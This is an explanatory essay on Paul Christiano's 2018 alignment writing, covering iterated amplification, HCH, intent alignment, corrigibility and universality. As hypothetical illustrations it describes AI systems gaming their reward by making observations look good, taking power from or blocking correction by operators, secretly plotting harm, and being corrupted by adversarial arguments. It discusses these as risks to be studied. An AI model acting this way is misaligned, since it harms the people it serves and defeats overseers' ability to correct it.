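# Paul Christiano's AI alignment writing in 2018: intent alignment, universality and worst-case performance

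## Christiano's blog and the iterated amplification scheme

Paul Christiano is an American researcher in AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems that try to do what the people operating them want. He finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and joined the AI company OpenAI, where he eventually ran the language model alignment team (Filan 2021). In 2018 he was a researcher there and published his ideas about alignment on his blog, ai-alignment.com.

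The blog's main proposal was iterated amplification, a way to train AI systems on tasks too hard for any person to judge. A person works with several copies of a model to answer questions better than the person or the model could alone. A new model then learns to give the group's answers by itself, and the cycle repeats with copies of that model. In October 2018 OpenAI published its first experiments with the method. In November Christiano began republishing the main posts in a deliberate order on the AI Alignment Forum, a new site for technical alignment research.

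### Prosaic AI and the need to compete

Christiano's case for working on alignment early rested on the possibility of what he had called, in 2016, prosaic AGI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine that can do roughly whatever a human mind can. Prosaic AGI would come from scaling up methods much like those researchers already had, without anyone learning anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. He put the chance of this above 10%, which was enough for his argument. If AGI requires no great new insight, then waiting for one is a mistake, because researchers can work on aligning such a system now with nearly the information they would have once it existed. He also expected that an AGI built on some new idea would still share many techniques with prosaic AGI, so the alignment work would carry over.

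Some researchers, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of safe AI, thought that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible. Christiano replied that no argument for this was nearly rigorous enough to settle the question. He added that if it were infeasible, strong evidence of that would be very valuable, because the world would then have to rely on agreements to hold AI back.

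Christiano illustrated the danger with a hypothetical automated company. Its owners train it by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to get more of a numerical reward, and they use profit as the reward. The company makes cheaper widgets, but it may also lobby governments or extort rivals. Once it is more capable than its owners and the police, nobody has a ready way to make it serve the owners' wishes instead of increasing its reward. Everyone could agree to deploy only deliberately weakened systems, but anyone who didn't fully comply would gain an advantage.

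This is why Christiano insisted that safe systems be competitive, meaning about as capable and about as cheap to run as the unsafe ones that the same technology would allow. The further safe AI falls short of unsafe AI, the more pressure everyone is under to risk using the unsafe kind. In 2018 he said competitive pressure was, in some sense, the only reason there was a problem. He then qualified this, saying that without such pressure people would still rush to use AI to get richer, and perhaps a third of the problem would remain.

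### The training loop

A developer who wants a superhuman assistant can reward a model for outcomes that people like. This lets the model discover strategies no human would think of, but the model then optimises whatever the reward happens to measure. Training the model to copy a person is less risky but limits it to about that person's level. Iterated amplification aims to keep training by imitation, or by a method nearly as safe, while raising the level of what the model copies.

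1. A person, H, trains a first model, A[0], to do tasks as H would. A[0] is no wiser than H, but it is faster, and H can run many copies of it.
2. H takes a question, splits it into sub-questions, gives each to a copy of A[0], and combines the answers. This is amplification, and the group of H plus copies is Amplify(H, A[0]).
3. A new model, A[1], learns to produce directly what the slow and expensive group produces. This is distillation.
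4. H now works with copies of A[1], the group Amplify(H, A[1]) trains A[2], and so on. In general A[n+1] = Distill(Amplify(H, A[n])).

A model's overseer is whoever judges its behaviour during training. H alone oversees the first model, and the amplified group oversees each later one. The safety argument depends on this change because the overseer should always be smarter than the model it is training. Christiano's preface to the sequence (2018) states the hope as an induction. If a team of the best aligned agents so far can safely oversee the training of a slightly smarter one, then alignment can pass from an aligned human up to very intelligent systems.

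*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) uses the question of which of two designs for a city's transit system is better to show how the answer to a single question might improve. A[0] can give only a snap judgement like H's.

In the first round, H asks separate copies of A[0] which design is more useful, which costs less overall, and what could go wrong with each. The answers are still snap judgements, but each is on a narrower point, and H weighs them against one another. A[1] learns to reach conclusions of that quality in one step. Its training also covers many other questions, including "which costs less overall?".

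In the second round, H asks A[1] the same three questions. When H asks a copy of A[1] about the cost, its answer reflects training on a group that had split cost into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city, and had decided how to weigh present against future spending. H's final verdict therefore draws on two layers of analysis, though H did no more work than before. The verdict also contains value judgements, such as which risks a city should accept, which the model learns from how H combines the answers, without anyone writing them down as a separate objective.

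In theory, the group's capability grows quickly. If A[0] is worth one H and H always asks three sub-questions, the first group is worth four people, the second 1 + 3 × 4 = 13, and the third 40. This count makes the strong assumption that distillation loses nothing. Zhu (2018), in *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, describes the loop more cautiously as two steps forward in amplification and one step back in distillation. The step back is useful because it leaves each new model weaker than the group that checks it.

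Zhu says that readers commonly mistake the distillation step for pure imitation. In Christiano's fuller version, imitation mainly gives a new model its starting point. Most of the assurance comes from reinforcement learning in which the amplified group scores the model's actions and questions it about its reasons. Thorough questioning takes a lot of work, so the group does it at random and punishes subversion heavily, much as a tax authority audits a few returns and relies on the penalty to deter cheating on the rest. This works only if the group can tell an honest explanation from a convincing false one. Zhu reports that Christiano was then spending most of his effort on the open problem of getting models to describe their own reasoning comprehensibly.

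### HCH and the comparison with AlphaGo Zero

In January 2016 Christiano described an idealised endpoint for the loop, which he named HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". A person, Hugh, has a machine that answers any question Q exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. Hugh can thus consult a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, forming a tree of people who pass sub-questions down and answers up. In symbols, HCH(Q) = H(Q, HCH), where H(Q, HCH) is Hugh's answer to Q when he can consult HCH.

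HCH appears on both sides of that equation, so the definition can fail to determine an answer. If every Hugh passes his question on unchanged, any answer satisfies the equation. The tree is useful only if questions get simpler on the way down, until some Hugh can answer without help. Christiano offered HCH as the best precise specification he had of a person's "enlightened judgment", but acknowledged that it had many problems. He also defined versions that someone could build. For a real prediction algorithm P, HCHᴾ is P's prediction of what a person would say after consulting HCHᴾ. HCHᴾ can be no more capable than P, and he suspected that it would be less capable.

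One of two recurring confusions about HCH in 2018 was over what the people in the tree can do. In what Zhu calls weak HCH, they only ask and answer questions. In strong HCH, they also send one another messages and share an external memory, which lets the tree carry out any computation that a general-purpose computer can. By mid-2018, Christiano used "HCH" to mean the strong version, while most readers still took it to mean the weak one. The question of universality is whether even strong HCH is capable and safe enough.

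A trained model would not contain such a tree, although readers also imagined that it would. The tree exists only while H and the copies are working together, and distillation discards it. Christiano and colleagues consider this an advantage, because solving a problem in separate pieces is often much less efficient than looking at it whole, and the trained model can learn its own method of reaching the answer.

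Christiano's favourite comparison was with AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that taught itself Go. Christiano (2017) explains in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* that the program learns two functions of the board: p, which predicts the move it will eventually choose, and v, which predicts who will win. To pick a move, it runs 1,600 steps of tree search guided by p and v. Training then adjusts p to predict the move that the search found. A better p makes the next search stronger, which in turn gives p a better target to train on. In iterated amplification, the model A corresponds to p, and H working with copies of A corresponds to the search.

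Christiano himself noted a limit to the analogy. Search improves p by pursuing a fixed goal, winning, and a search that pursued a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment. He hoped that letting a well-disposed model "think longer" would. A reader of the post pointed out another difference. Someone wins every simulated game of Go, even one between bad players, so AlphaGo Zero keeps getting corrected by real results, whereas H and the copies have no such external check. The reply agreed that AlphaGo Zero was better grounded and more likely to be stable, and gave this as one reason for running experiments. Alex Mennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, added that people measure a Go program on a single axis, so the comparison hides the difference between a system becoming more capable and one staying aligned.

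Christiano's demand for competitiveness also met resistance. In 2017 he had guessed a chance of "perhaps as high as 50%" that the basic strategy could eventually train benign agents as good as the state of the art in one main branch of reinforcement learning. Another commenter on his AlphaGo Zero post thought that any restriction strict enough to make distillation safe would be far too great a handicap. The commenter guessed at a 5% chance that OpenAI could build an aligned AGI by amplification in at most twice the time an unrestricted one would take, and a 30% chance for at most ten times. This estimate covered only a narrow form of the scheme, with supervised learning (training on worked examples) at every distillation step, and the commenter knew of no strong evidence either way.

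### The October 2018 experiments

The October paper tested whether the amplification loop could run without correct answers to check against. OpenAI's announcement of 22 October, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), motivates the method with the example of defending a computer network. No one can judge every detail of such a defence, but a person can split it into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and the interaction of the two, and can tell whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. The experiments used five much simpler puzzles with known solutions, which the researchers pretended not to know.

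| Task | Question for the model | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after k applications of a fixed reshuffling of 64 items? | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of one variable, when many variables depend on earlier ones? | 6,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the cluster that contains a given point? | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How many steps separate two points in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links? | 24,000 |
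| Wildcard search | What do the values of all entries that match a pattern add up to? | 10,000 |

A hand-written algorithm, not a human, played H and split each question by a fixed rule. In the reshuffling task, the rule for applying the reshuffling 2k times is to apply it k times, then k times again, or σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)). H could look up a single application, so it could answer for two or three applications without help. Once the model had learned those answers, H could use it to answer for four to seven applications, then eight to fifteen, and so on up to 63.

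Christiano and colleagues ran four training processes at the same time rather than in separate rounds. H answered sample questions with the help of the current model, X, and the system recorded each sub-question and answer. A second model, H′, learned from these records to predict H's choices. H′ then took H's place and worked with X to answer a large number of questions, and X trained on those answers. Using H′ reduces the work required of H, who in a real application would be a person with little time to spare.

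The researchers compared this with ordinary supervised learning, in which the model sees the correct answers. Amplification solved all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown, and it used about twice as much computation per question. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of labelled examples, while amplification called on H between 6,000 and 24,000 times, so learning to split a problem took far less data than learning to solve it from examples. Errors built up with depth, because a correct answer at one level depended on several correct answers from the level below, but the loss at each level was slight.

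That is decent evidence that a model can learn from a target that improves as the model does, without drifting off course. But Christiano and colleagues state that the experiments give no information about whether humans can decompose interesting real-world tasks, or whether a model could learn such messy decompositions. The puzzles also had right answers, and the hand-written H always split them correctly and had no goals, so the experiments could not show whether good intentions survive repeated distillation. The researchers used supervised learning throughout, though they expected many important applications to need a learned reward. They also chose the training questions so that every sub-question had a reasonable chance of appearing. In a realistic setting, the designer would have to arrange that coverage without knowing what H will ask.

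For harder tasks, the paper offers an argument instead of data. Human organisations often outperform individuals, and copies of a model should be easier to coordinate than staff because they can work one after another and have no office politics. The collaboration need not be efficient. If ten copies do 10% better than one, the model can still learn from the group. This argument is persuasive for a single round. Over many rounds, the gains add up only if distillation loses less than amplification adds, and the toy tasks were an easy test of that because the model could reach nearly perfect accuracy on them.

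### The sequence and Zhu's FAQ

In the first half of 2018, readers had to piece these ideas together. Much of the debate took place on the discussion site LessWrong. The site's index of posts, *Iterated Amplification*, lists Christiano's offer in March of a prize for finding probable problems with the scheme, a critique by Stuart Armstrong later that month, a post in April titled "My confusions with Paul's Agenda", and a long challenge by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky in May. Ajeya Cotra, of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, had written a short summary for Christiano's blog, and in early March habryka (2018) called it "very understandable" in *Explanation of Paul's AI-Alignment agenda by Ajeya Cotra*.

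The Alignment Forum sequence put the material in order. Its contents page carries the date 29 October 2018, and the preface followed on 10 November. Christiano planned a post every two or three days, and the releases ran into February 2019. Christiano (2018), in *Iterated Amplification*, arranged 22 posts after the preface in five parts:

- **Problem statement:** *The Steering Problem*, *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, *An unaligned benchmark* and *Prosaic AI alignment*, on what the scheme is for.
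- **Basic intuition:** four posts on agents that act as their overseer would approve, on HCH and on corrigibility, a disposition to accept correction and keep the operator in control. Christiano thought these intuitions might matter more than the scheme.
- **The scheme:** five posts, among them Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, the October paper and the AlphaGo Zero comparison. Christiano called this part the core.
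- **What needs doing:** four posts on the components that the scheme assumes and nobody yet had.
- **Possible approaches:** five posts on how to supply them, including techniques for worst-case performance.

The preface was new and the October paper was nearly new, but the other posts below had first appeared between seven months and four years earlier.

| Post | First appeared | On the Forum |
|---|---|---|
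| *The Steering Problem* (abridged) | 2014 | November 2018 |
| *Humans Consulting HCH* | 29 January 2016 | November 2018 |
| *Prosaic AI alignment* | 19 November 2016 | November 2018 |
| *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* | 19 October 2017 | January 2019 |
| *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Cotra) | by 5 March 2018 | November 2018 |
| *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* | 7 April 2018 | November 2018 |
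| *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* | October 2018 | January 2019 |

The third part probably helped readers of the scattered posts the most. They had seen the scheme described as a personal assistant with helpers, as a tree of questions and as a relative of AlphaGo Zero, and could reasonably have wondered whether these were rival proposals. Christiano presented them as variants of one idea and advised readers to pick whichever description they found clearest and skim the others. He named *Benign model-free RL* as the general outline, which could accommodate different methods of learning rewards, amplifying and making models robust. The fourth and fifth parts then listed what the outline still lacked. In his preface, Christiano calls the whole a research programme and not a worked-out solution.

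The sequence's new order did not help every reader. Commenting on Christiano's *The Steering Problem*, one reader recalled that the post had first made the motive for the research clear to them. Another, who had been through much of the sequence twice, could not see why the post came first, because the steering problem is about making good use of existing human-level abilities, while iterated amplification trains a system from scratch. That complaint seems fair, and the post's age explains the mismatch. In 2020, Chi Nguyen's *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* still described the sequence as something that "can be quite difficult to understand".

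Alex Zhu's FAQ came out on 1 July 2018, four months before the sequence. Zhu had been very confused by the agenda, had talked to others with similar confusions, and had repeatedly asked Christiano for clarification. Christiano found serious errors in earlier drafts and asked for corrections. He had no major disagreement with the published text and endorsed it as a reasonable representation of his views, though he might have put many small points differently. This makes the FAQ more authoritative than most outside summaries, but the answers are Zhu's, and Zhu admits to still being confused about the sense in which HCH would approve of a trained model's thinking. Christiano at first planned to include the FAQ as an appendix to the sequence, but the later contents page omits it.

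Zhu's most useful correction may have been about how close Christiano's agenda was to completion. People tended to hear that Christiano was optimistic about it and conclude that he thought he had solved alignment. Zhu writes that it was "not very close" and warns that some of the remaining problems might prove extraordinarily difficult.

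## Intent alignment as a definition of the problem

Iterated amplification is meant to preserve alignment from a person through a series of increasingly capable models, so the scheme depends on what "aligned" means. In the post *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, dated 7 April 2018, Christiano defined an AI, A, as aligned with an operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". Solving alignment then means finding a way to build powerful AI that meets this condition.

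The post grew out of a long exchange with Wei Dai, a computer engineer and one of Christiano's most persistent questioners. Dai could not tell which errors an AI could make and still count as aligned. Christiano answered, roughly, that it could make any error as long as its motives were right.

### Motives and mistakes

Christiano compares A to a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible to do what H wants. Such an assistant might still:

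- misunderstand an instruction, or be wrong about what H wants at that moment;
- know too little about the world to see that an action has a bad side effect;
- see the side effect but not realise that H would mind it;
- build an unaligned AI while attempting to build an aligned one.

Learning more about H would make the assistant better at the job, but no more aligned. The last item shows that an assistant can meet the definition and still make a well-meant mistake that could do as much damage as malice.

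Christiano intends "A is trying to do what H wants" to be read *de dicto* rather than *de re*, a distinction from philosophy. Suppose A thinks H likes apples and goes out to buy some, but H prefers oranges. On the *de dicto* reading, which concerns the description A is acting under, A is aligned because it is trying to do "what H wants" and is merely wrong about what that is. A would not be aligned on the *de re* reading, which concerns the particular thing A is trying to do, because H doesn't want apples. An aligned A would also try to do what H wants when deciding whether to ask H a question. It would weigh how much the choice matters to H, how sure it is already and how annoying the interruption would be, and it could get that wrong too.

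Harder cases came up in the exchange with Dai. An AI might run simulations of people so detailed that the simulated people suffer, without noticing that this is a moral problem. Christiano called that a moral error by an aligned AI. An AI that secretly plots to kill everyone is not aligned, since it keeps the plot secret because it knows H would object.

He also listed disasters that he would not count as alignment failures. An AI might give in to someone who threatens to blow up the world, though H would on reflection have refused, or it might accept a risk of extinction that H would find far too high. He argued that people will face such problems whether or not they build AI, and that the solutions probably have little in common with the techniques that stop an AI from killing its operators. Alex Zhu had classed every item on the list as an alignment failure. Zhu expected a well-meaning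 AI to be catastrophic by default if it was bad at working out what is right. Christiano thought Zhu was imagining an AI that was very clever in some ways and implausibly dim in others. He argued that an AI needs little philosophical skill to notice that a permanently binding agreement is a big deal and to consult H before signing.

### What the definition leaves out or leaves vague

Christiano had earlier called his subject "the AI control problem", following the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The control problem is how to cope with an AI whose preferences may differ from its operator's, and one solution would be to lock the AI in a secure box. Alignment is the narrower problem of avoiding that difference altogether. It also excludes the question of what is good. An aligned AI would try to find out which action is right but, like a person, might fail.

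Christiano calls the definition in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* "extremely imprecise". One difficulty is the word "trying". He thinks it is a mistake to say that a machine-learning system is trying to achieve whatever objective its training optimised. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but people mostly don't try to maximise it. The definition also doesn't specify why A helps H, so it covers both an AI that shares H's values and one that helps in return for something else, though the second might stop helping when the bargain no longer suits it.

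Christiano considered "what H wants" even more problematic, and he counted clarifying it as part of the alignment problem. In later comments he explained that he meant an idealised kind of wanting that he could not yet define. Dai had taken the phrase in its everyday sense, as what H currently believes he wants. An AI that faithfully serves a badly confused operator is aligned in the everyday sense, but in the idealised sense it may be making a mistake.

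Dai had asked for a more formal definition, such as calling an AI X% aligned if, given unlimited computing power, it would achieve X% of the greatest value physically possible. Christiano objected that this describes only how the AI would behave with unlimited computing power, while many of the errors that worried Dai come from an AI's limited understanding of people. He preferred to make progress on the problem and expected better definitions to follow.

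### Motivation first, competence second

When the post reappeared on the Alignment Forum in November 2018, Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote a comment that became almost as influential as the post. Researchers had usually split the problem into defining the behaviour they wanted and then optimising for it. Shah read Christiano as proposing instead to build an AI that is trying to do what people want, and then to make it competent enough to succeed.

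Shah mainly argued that the new split puts the urgent difficulty in one place. An AI that is trying to help will make mistakes, but it seems much less likely to cause human extinction. Under the older split, failure in either half can be fatal. A slightly wrong definition can lead to terrible results once a powerful system optimises for it, and a correct definition is no use if the optimiser is unreliable. Shah also thought the new split was closer to something people already manage, since one person can sincerely try to help another, but nobody can specify or carry out the best possible behaviour for someone else's goals. Finally, Shah argued that years of modelling AI systems as maximisers of a fixed goal had produced many negative results and few positive ones.

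Shah admitted that the new split was informal and that little work existed to show it would be useful. Dai added that its two halves, motivation and competence, can't be fully separated. He argued that a correct statement of human goals could in principle be given to any sufficiently reliable optimiser, but a solution to motivation may not combine with a solution to competence. He imagined designers connecting a superintelligent question-answering machine to a perfect imitation of someone who wants to help H. The imitation carelessly asks an unsafe question, and the machine begins optimising for something destructive.

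Shah first called this a failure of competence, then said that the combined system had no single motivation to judge. Christiano replied that the combination is not aligned in situations where the imitation would ask such a question. This is consistent, but it makes alignment a property of a system in a particular situation. Dai reasonably asked when anyone could call an AI aligned without qualification. The example is uncomfortably close to iterated amplification, which also joins a person to a powerful source of answers.

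### The unaligned benchmark

Defining alignment by motive sets no standard of performance, so an assistant that tries hard and achieves nothing counts as perfectly aligned. Christiano supplied a standard in *An unaligned benchmark*, which comes after the definition in his sequence. The post describes a powerful AI that developers might plausibly build without solving alignment, and the task for alignment researchers is to build an aligned AI that performs as well.

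The design has three learned parts. The first predicts what the AI would observe after a given series of actions. The second learns from people's scores to rate those predicted futures. The third chooses actions and improves by tree search, much as AlphaGo Zero does. Christiano expected that people would soon be unable to follow why the system acted as it did and would have to score the predicted observations instead. The system could then find actions that make its observations look good while the world goes badly. He also thought the trained system might behave very differently in situations unlike its training, which raises the problem of malign failures.

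Christiano aimed to repair both faults while keeping the system competitive. Amplification addresses the scoring problem by giving the system an overseer that can understand what it is doing. The competitiveness benchmark rules out easy answers to the alignment problem, such as an AI that is safe because it only does what its operator could easily check. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) later divided the requirement into performance, cost and date, since a safe system can lose by being less capable, more expensive or later than its rivals. Christiano's benchmark mostly tests performance and cost, so a design could pass it and still arrive too late.

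### Corrigibility

Shah's hope that small flaws in motivation would do little harm rested on corrigibility, an idea Christiano had set out in 2017. In his use, a corrigible AI helps its operator find and correct the AI's mistakes, stay informed, and keep control of the AI and other resources. An AI that effectively pursued its operator's long-term values might temporarily take power away from the operator to expand faster or keep the operator safe. Christiano would call that AI aligned but not corrigible. His intuition was that corrigibility implies alignment, but not the reverse.

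Christiano argued that corrigibility reinforces itself. Most agents would rather build successors that share their own goals, so an agent with a slightly distorted version of the goals of its human operator, H, will pass the distortion on. A corrigible agent with the same distortion wants its successors to serve H's actual preferences. Even if it knows those preferences only roughly, it knows that H would want the approximation improved, so it helps H correct it, and later versions should become more corrigible. Christiano described this as a broad basin of attraction, meaning that training only has to produce an agent somewhere inside the basin.

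The argument greatly reduces what training has to achieve, which is why so much of Christiano's optimism depends on it. But in 2018 it was an intuition, without proof or experimental support. It assumes that the agent's mistakes are about H's preferences and not about what it means to accept correction. An agent with a distorted idea of "keeping H in control" might preserve that distortion. Whether corrigibility survives when copies of a model divide the work into small tasks is a further question, about universality.

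### Whether motivation is the urgent part

Dai accepted that the split could be useful, but he did not accept that everything urgent falls under motivation. He thought well-meaning AI could corrupt human values by giving people power too quickly for their moral development to keep up, offering pleasures more addictive than any video game, or sincerely making moral arguments that were wrong but extremely persuasive. One person's AI might also manipulate other people. If Alice can gain by manipulating Bob, an AI aligned with her might not stop her from using it to do so.

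Shah replied that a well-motivated AI would easily realise that it should avoid irreversible, high-impact actions while it helped people understand their values. Dai asked how an AI could tell which actions were high-impact before it knew what people valued. Shah suggested that it could predict which actions people would find crazy and seek approval for those, as an employee knows when to ask the manager. Dai thought this relied too much on the manager, because people's judgement is unreliable in situations far from ordinary experience.

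Shah was weakly optimistic that people would coordinate to solve the remaining problems. Dai asked why, in that case, people could not also coordinate to delay AI until researchers had solved the motivation problem. Shah answered that it is easier to agree on rules for a technology nobody has yet than to interrupt development already under way. The distinction is fair, but Shah presented it as a reason found afterwards for an existing intuition.

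Christiano used rough estimates to argue for putting motivation first. He gave a chance of more than a third that AI would be solidly superhuman within 20 "subjective years", and guessed that alignment failure would then destroy about 20% of the future's value. Together, these estimates imply a loss of about 0.3% per year. He thought work on how values change was perhaps ten times less cost-effective. Dai put both risks above 20% if superhuman AI arrived in that time. He said that about 20 researchers worked full time on motivation and, as far as he knew, none on the corruption of values. Even on Christiano's figures, he said, there should be about two. Christiano agreed that a ratio of ten to one was roughly right. In 2021 he told Filan that he put the expected loss from alignment failure at 10–20%.

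These numbers are guesses, and neither man claimed otherwise. Dai's objection succeeds against Christiano's original defence of the definition, because the post partly justified the narrow meaning by calling the excluded problems "much less urgent". Christiano conceded that he should not have written this, and that nobody should use a definition to settle research priorities. He still thought motivation was the most urgent part, but he treated this as a separate judgement that people could accept or reject without changing what "alignment" means.

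### Kosoy's review

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of learning agents, reviewed the post for LessWrong's retrospective vote on posts from 2018. Kosoy thought that intent alignment was too ill-defined to guide research and that, where it was well defined, it was too weak to make an AI safe.

The first charge concerns inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI infers a person's goals from their behaviour. If its assumptions about human behaviour are bad enough, it will infer an entirely wrong goal. Shah said that such a system, as Kosoy had described it, is not trying to do what the person wants, and is even more clearly not corrigible. Yet the shopper who buys apples is also wrong about what H wants, and Christiano calls that shopper aligned. A plausible difference is that the shopper would go back for oranges once H complained, while a system that treated its inferred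 goal as final would carry on. If so, the distinction that the definition draws with the word "trying" depends largely on corrigibility.

Kosoy argued that the definition was too weak by imagining a well-meaning AI, Alpha, and a hostile superintelligence, Beta. Beta gives Alpha reason to believe that it is in one of Beta's simulations, where the user would approve some irreversible action. Alpha takes the action in the real world, still with good motives, and the results are disastrous for the real user. Shah answered that if Alpha could predict the real user's refusal, it was not corrigible and hardly intent-aligned. Kosoy replied that Alpha might be unable to predict this, and that adding corrigibility as a further condition amounted to conceding that the definition was too weak.

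Kosoy's alternative was to state formal assumptions about the world and prove from them that an AI would not do much worse than it could have done. Shah objected that the conclusion then depends entirely on the assumptions, just as it would in an argument from intent alignment, and that realistic assumptions are very hard to state. He compared the choice to counting whether heads or tails comes up more often in 21 coin tosses. An easily built counter that misreads 1% of tosses is a better plan than a perfect one with only a 50% chance of being ready in time. This comparison supports working on intent alignment first, but it doesn't show that intent alignment is sufficient, and Kosoy's example remains a good reason to think it isn't.

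### The dispute over the word "alignment"

Christiano had dropped the term "control" in 2017 after an email discussion in which Rob Bensinger of MIRI proposed "AI alignment". Dai objected that MIRI already used the new term more broadly. On Arbital, a website that explained many of MIRI's ideas, "alignment" covered the whole study of how to develop advanced AI with good outcomes, including forecasts of how fast an AI might gain abilities. A reader who heard that someone was optimistic about "alignment" could easily think the larger problem was nearly solved.

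Dai suggested keeping "alignment" for the broad field and calling Christiano's part "motivation". Christiano replied that nearly all work called "alignment" already fitted his narrower meaning, and that "beneficial AI" could cover the rest. Dai would have accepted this if everyone had switched, but they didn't. Christiano eventually settled on "intent alignment", the term he used with Filan in 2021. Others contrasted it with "outcome alignment", but disagreed over whether the outcome was what a person had asked for or what would serve the person's true goals.

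Later definitions kept parts of his distinction. Google DeepMind's April 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, with Shah as its first author, defines misalignment as an AI knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent. It classes harm that the AI did not foresee as "mistakes". This resembles his 2018 split between motive and error, but it replaces the vague "trying" with what the AI knows, and the operator with the developer. Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* defines an AI that has "gone rogue" by its behaviour, as one that seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended. The broad meaning of alignment has survived too. Nyrup (2026), in *Travis LaCroix's Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem*, gives the standard definition of value alignment as ensuring that AI systems' goals or values in some sense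 match human values and interests.

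## Universality and the safety of combined reasoners

Iterated amplification relies on a group of limited reasoners to oversee a model that may be cleverer than any one of them. For this to work, enough limited reasoners working together for long enough must be able to do any reasoning that a powerful AI might do, which Christiano calls universality. Combining well-meaning reasoners must also not create a new danger. Christiano treated both conditions as open questions. In *Capability amplification*, which he reissued on the Alignment Forum on 20 January 2019, he rated building a more capable group as less tractable than the other problems he had outlined.

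### Two billion years of reflection

In *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, Zhu argues for universality on the ground that every difficult insight comes from a chain of easier ones. Zhu illustrates this with a person of IQ 120 who knows only arithmetic and has to prove Fermat's last theorem, a problem that defeated mathematicians for over 300 years. The argument has four premises:

1. A person with an IQ of 180 could prove the theorem in 2,000 years, starting from arithmetic.
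2. A person with an IQ of 160 could make as much progress in 100 years as the first person makes in one.
3. The same exchange rate holds between IQs of 140 and 160.
4. It also holds between IQs of 120 and 140.

The person with an IQ of 120 would therefore need 2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 years, or 2 billion.

Zhu supports the first premise by saying that people with IQs under 180 made most mathematical progress. That is probably true, but they needed far more than 2,000 years of combined work. They also had different talents and caught one another's mistakes, while Zhu's reasoner works alone and has to find its own errors.

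The other three premises treat a gap of 20 IQ points as a difference in speed. But the less intelligent reasoner might never grasp some idea, or might make errors faster than it finds them, and extra time would not help. Ruling this out assumes universality over small gaps, so the calculation illustrates the claim more than it supports it. Christiano accepts that there is a barrier somewhere. According to Zhu, he thinks that chimpanzees are not universal reasoners but that most humans above some threshold of intelligence are. The premises do not show that this threshold is below 120.

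Two billion years is about 730 billion days of work. If each person asks three sub-questions and distillation loses nothing, 25 rounds of amplification would produce a group large enough to do that work in a day. It is less clear whether people who each work for only a day can build on what the others have done. Zhu considers how people who don't know calculus could design a rocket, and suggests that the knowledge would build up in a shared memory, which the people would serve much as ants serve a colony. Zhu is unsure how this would work in detail.

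### Yudkowsky's bureaucracy

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought that a group like this would be dangerous even if it worked. He wrote a rough summary of his objections on 16 March 2018. It appeared in May as *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (Yudkowsky, 2018), with Christiano's replies between the paragraphs. Yudkowsky warned that he might have misunderstood the proposal. His general complaint was that Christiano's answer to one objection tended to make another worse, so Yudkowsky could see no consistent version of the whole scheme.

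Yudkowsky had earlier pressed Christiano to describe the group as it would be before training compressed it into a model. Christiano described people who live for a single day and put one another in touch, none of them knowing the global picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment in which someone who speaks only English follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols. Yudkowsky holds that the whole room can understand Chinese even though the person inside does not. By the same reasoning, that person can't express a taste in food when the room orders from a restaurant. Good people who carry out the steps of a computation can't make it serve good ends if none of them understands what it is doing.

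Yudkowsky's test case was Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that uses the curvature of the error. Each worker has only one day, starting with a knowledge of arithmetic and able to learn algebra by evening. Yudkowsky took this limit from Christiano, whose training method needs more examples than anyone could collect if each took a month. He chose Hessian-free optimisation because he knew of no everyday metaphor that would let such a worker use it in a design. The group might still invent it by running a larger program that no worker understood, but then each worker would be like "an immortal dog" trained to operate a computer.

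Christiano agreed that a system of aligned parts need not be aligned, and wrote that he had never argued that a system made of aligned neurons is aligned. He thought misalignment results from specific optimisation pressures, so he planned to start with weak agents free of those pressures, combine them in ways that add capability without introducing the pressures, and repeat. He thought the dispute about Hessian-free optimisation was over how far people can decompose intellectual work, and he proposed to settle it by experiment. Inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of the time, so he wanted simpler tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results.

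This reply removes the need for any worker to understand the whole, but someone still has to notice when a harmless-looking question starts the wrong kind of optimisation. In Christiano's example, a group asks "What does the user want?", gets back a description of the user's values, and then asks what behaviour is best according to those values. Each question seems sensible, but together they set the group to maximising an approximate goal, and stopping the user from interfering may be a good way to do that. In a later exchange with Wei Dai, Christiano preferred to ask what one should do given one's best guess about the user's values, which leaves a reason to check back with the user. Zhu describes a more mundane failure, in which one team decides that more views will raise YouTube's revenue and another increases the views by counting each one three times.

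Christiano thought people would need more than good sense to avoid such mistakes. He expected the scheme to succeed only if researchers first made theoretical progress on which kinds of optimisation undermine corrigibility. This concedes a good deal to Yudkowsky. The composition argument does not rule out a safe bureaucracy, but in 2018 nobody could say what rules its members should follow.

### Splitting up dangerous inputs

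A group with good rules can still receive a harmful input. Christiano defined an attack as a sequence of messages that makes an agent stop behaving cooperatively, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the group. Random lapses worried him less, because if each copy of him turned destructive on one day in a million, a large group could outvote the few bad members. But ten copies that read the same corrupting argument will all be corrupted. Security amplification means combining the copies so that an input that corrupts the group is harder to find than one that corrupts a single member.

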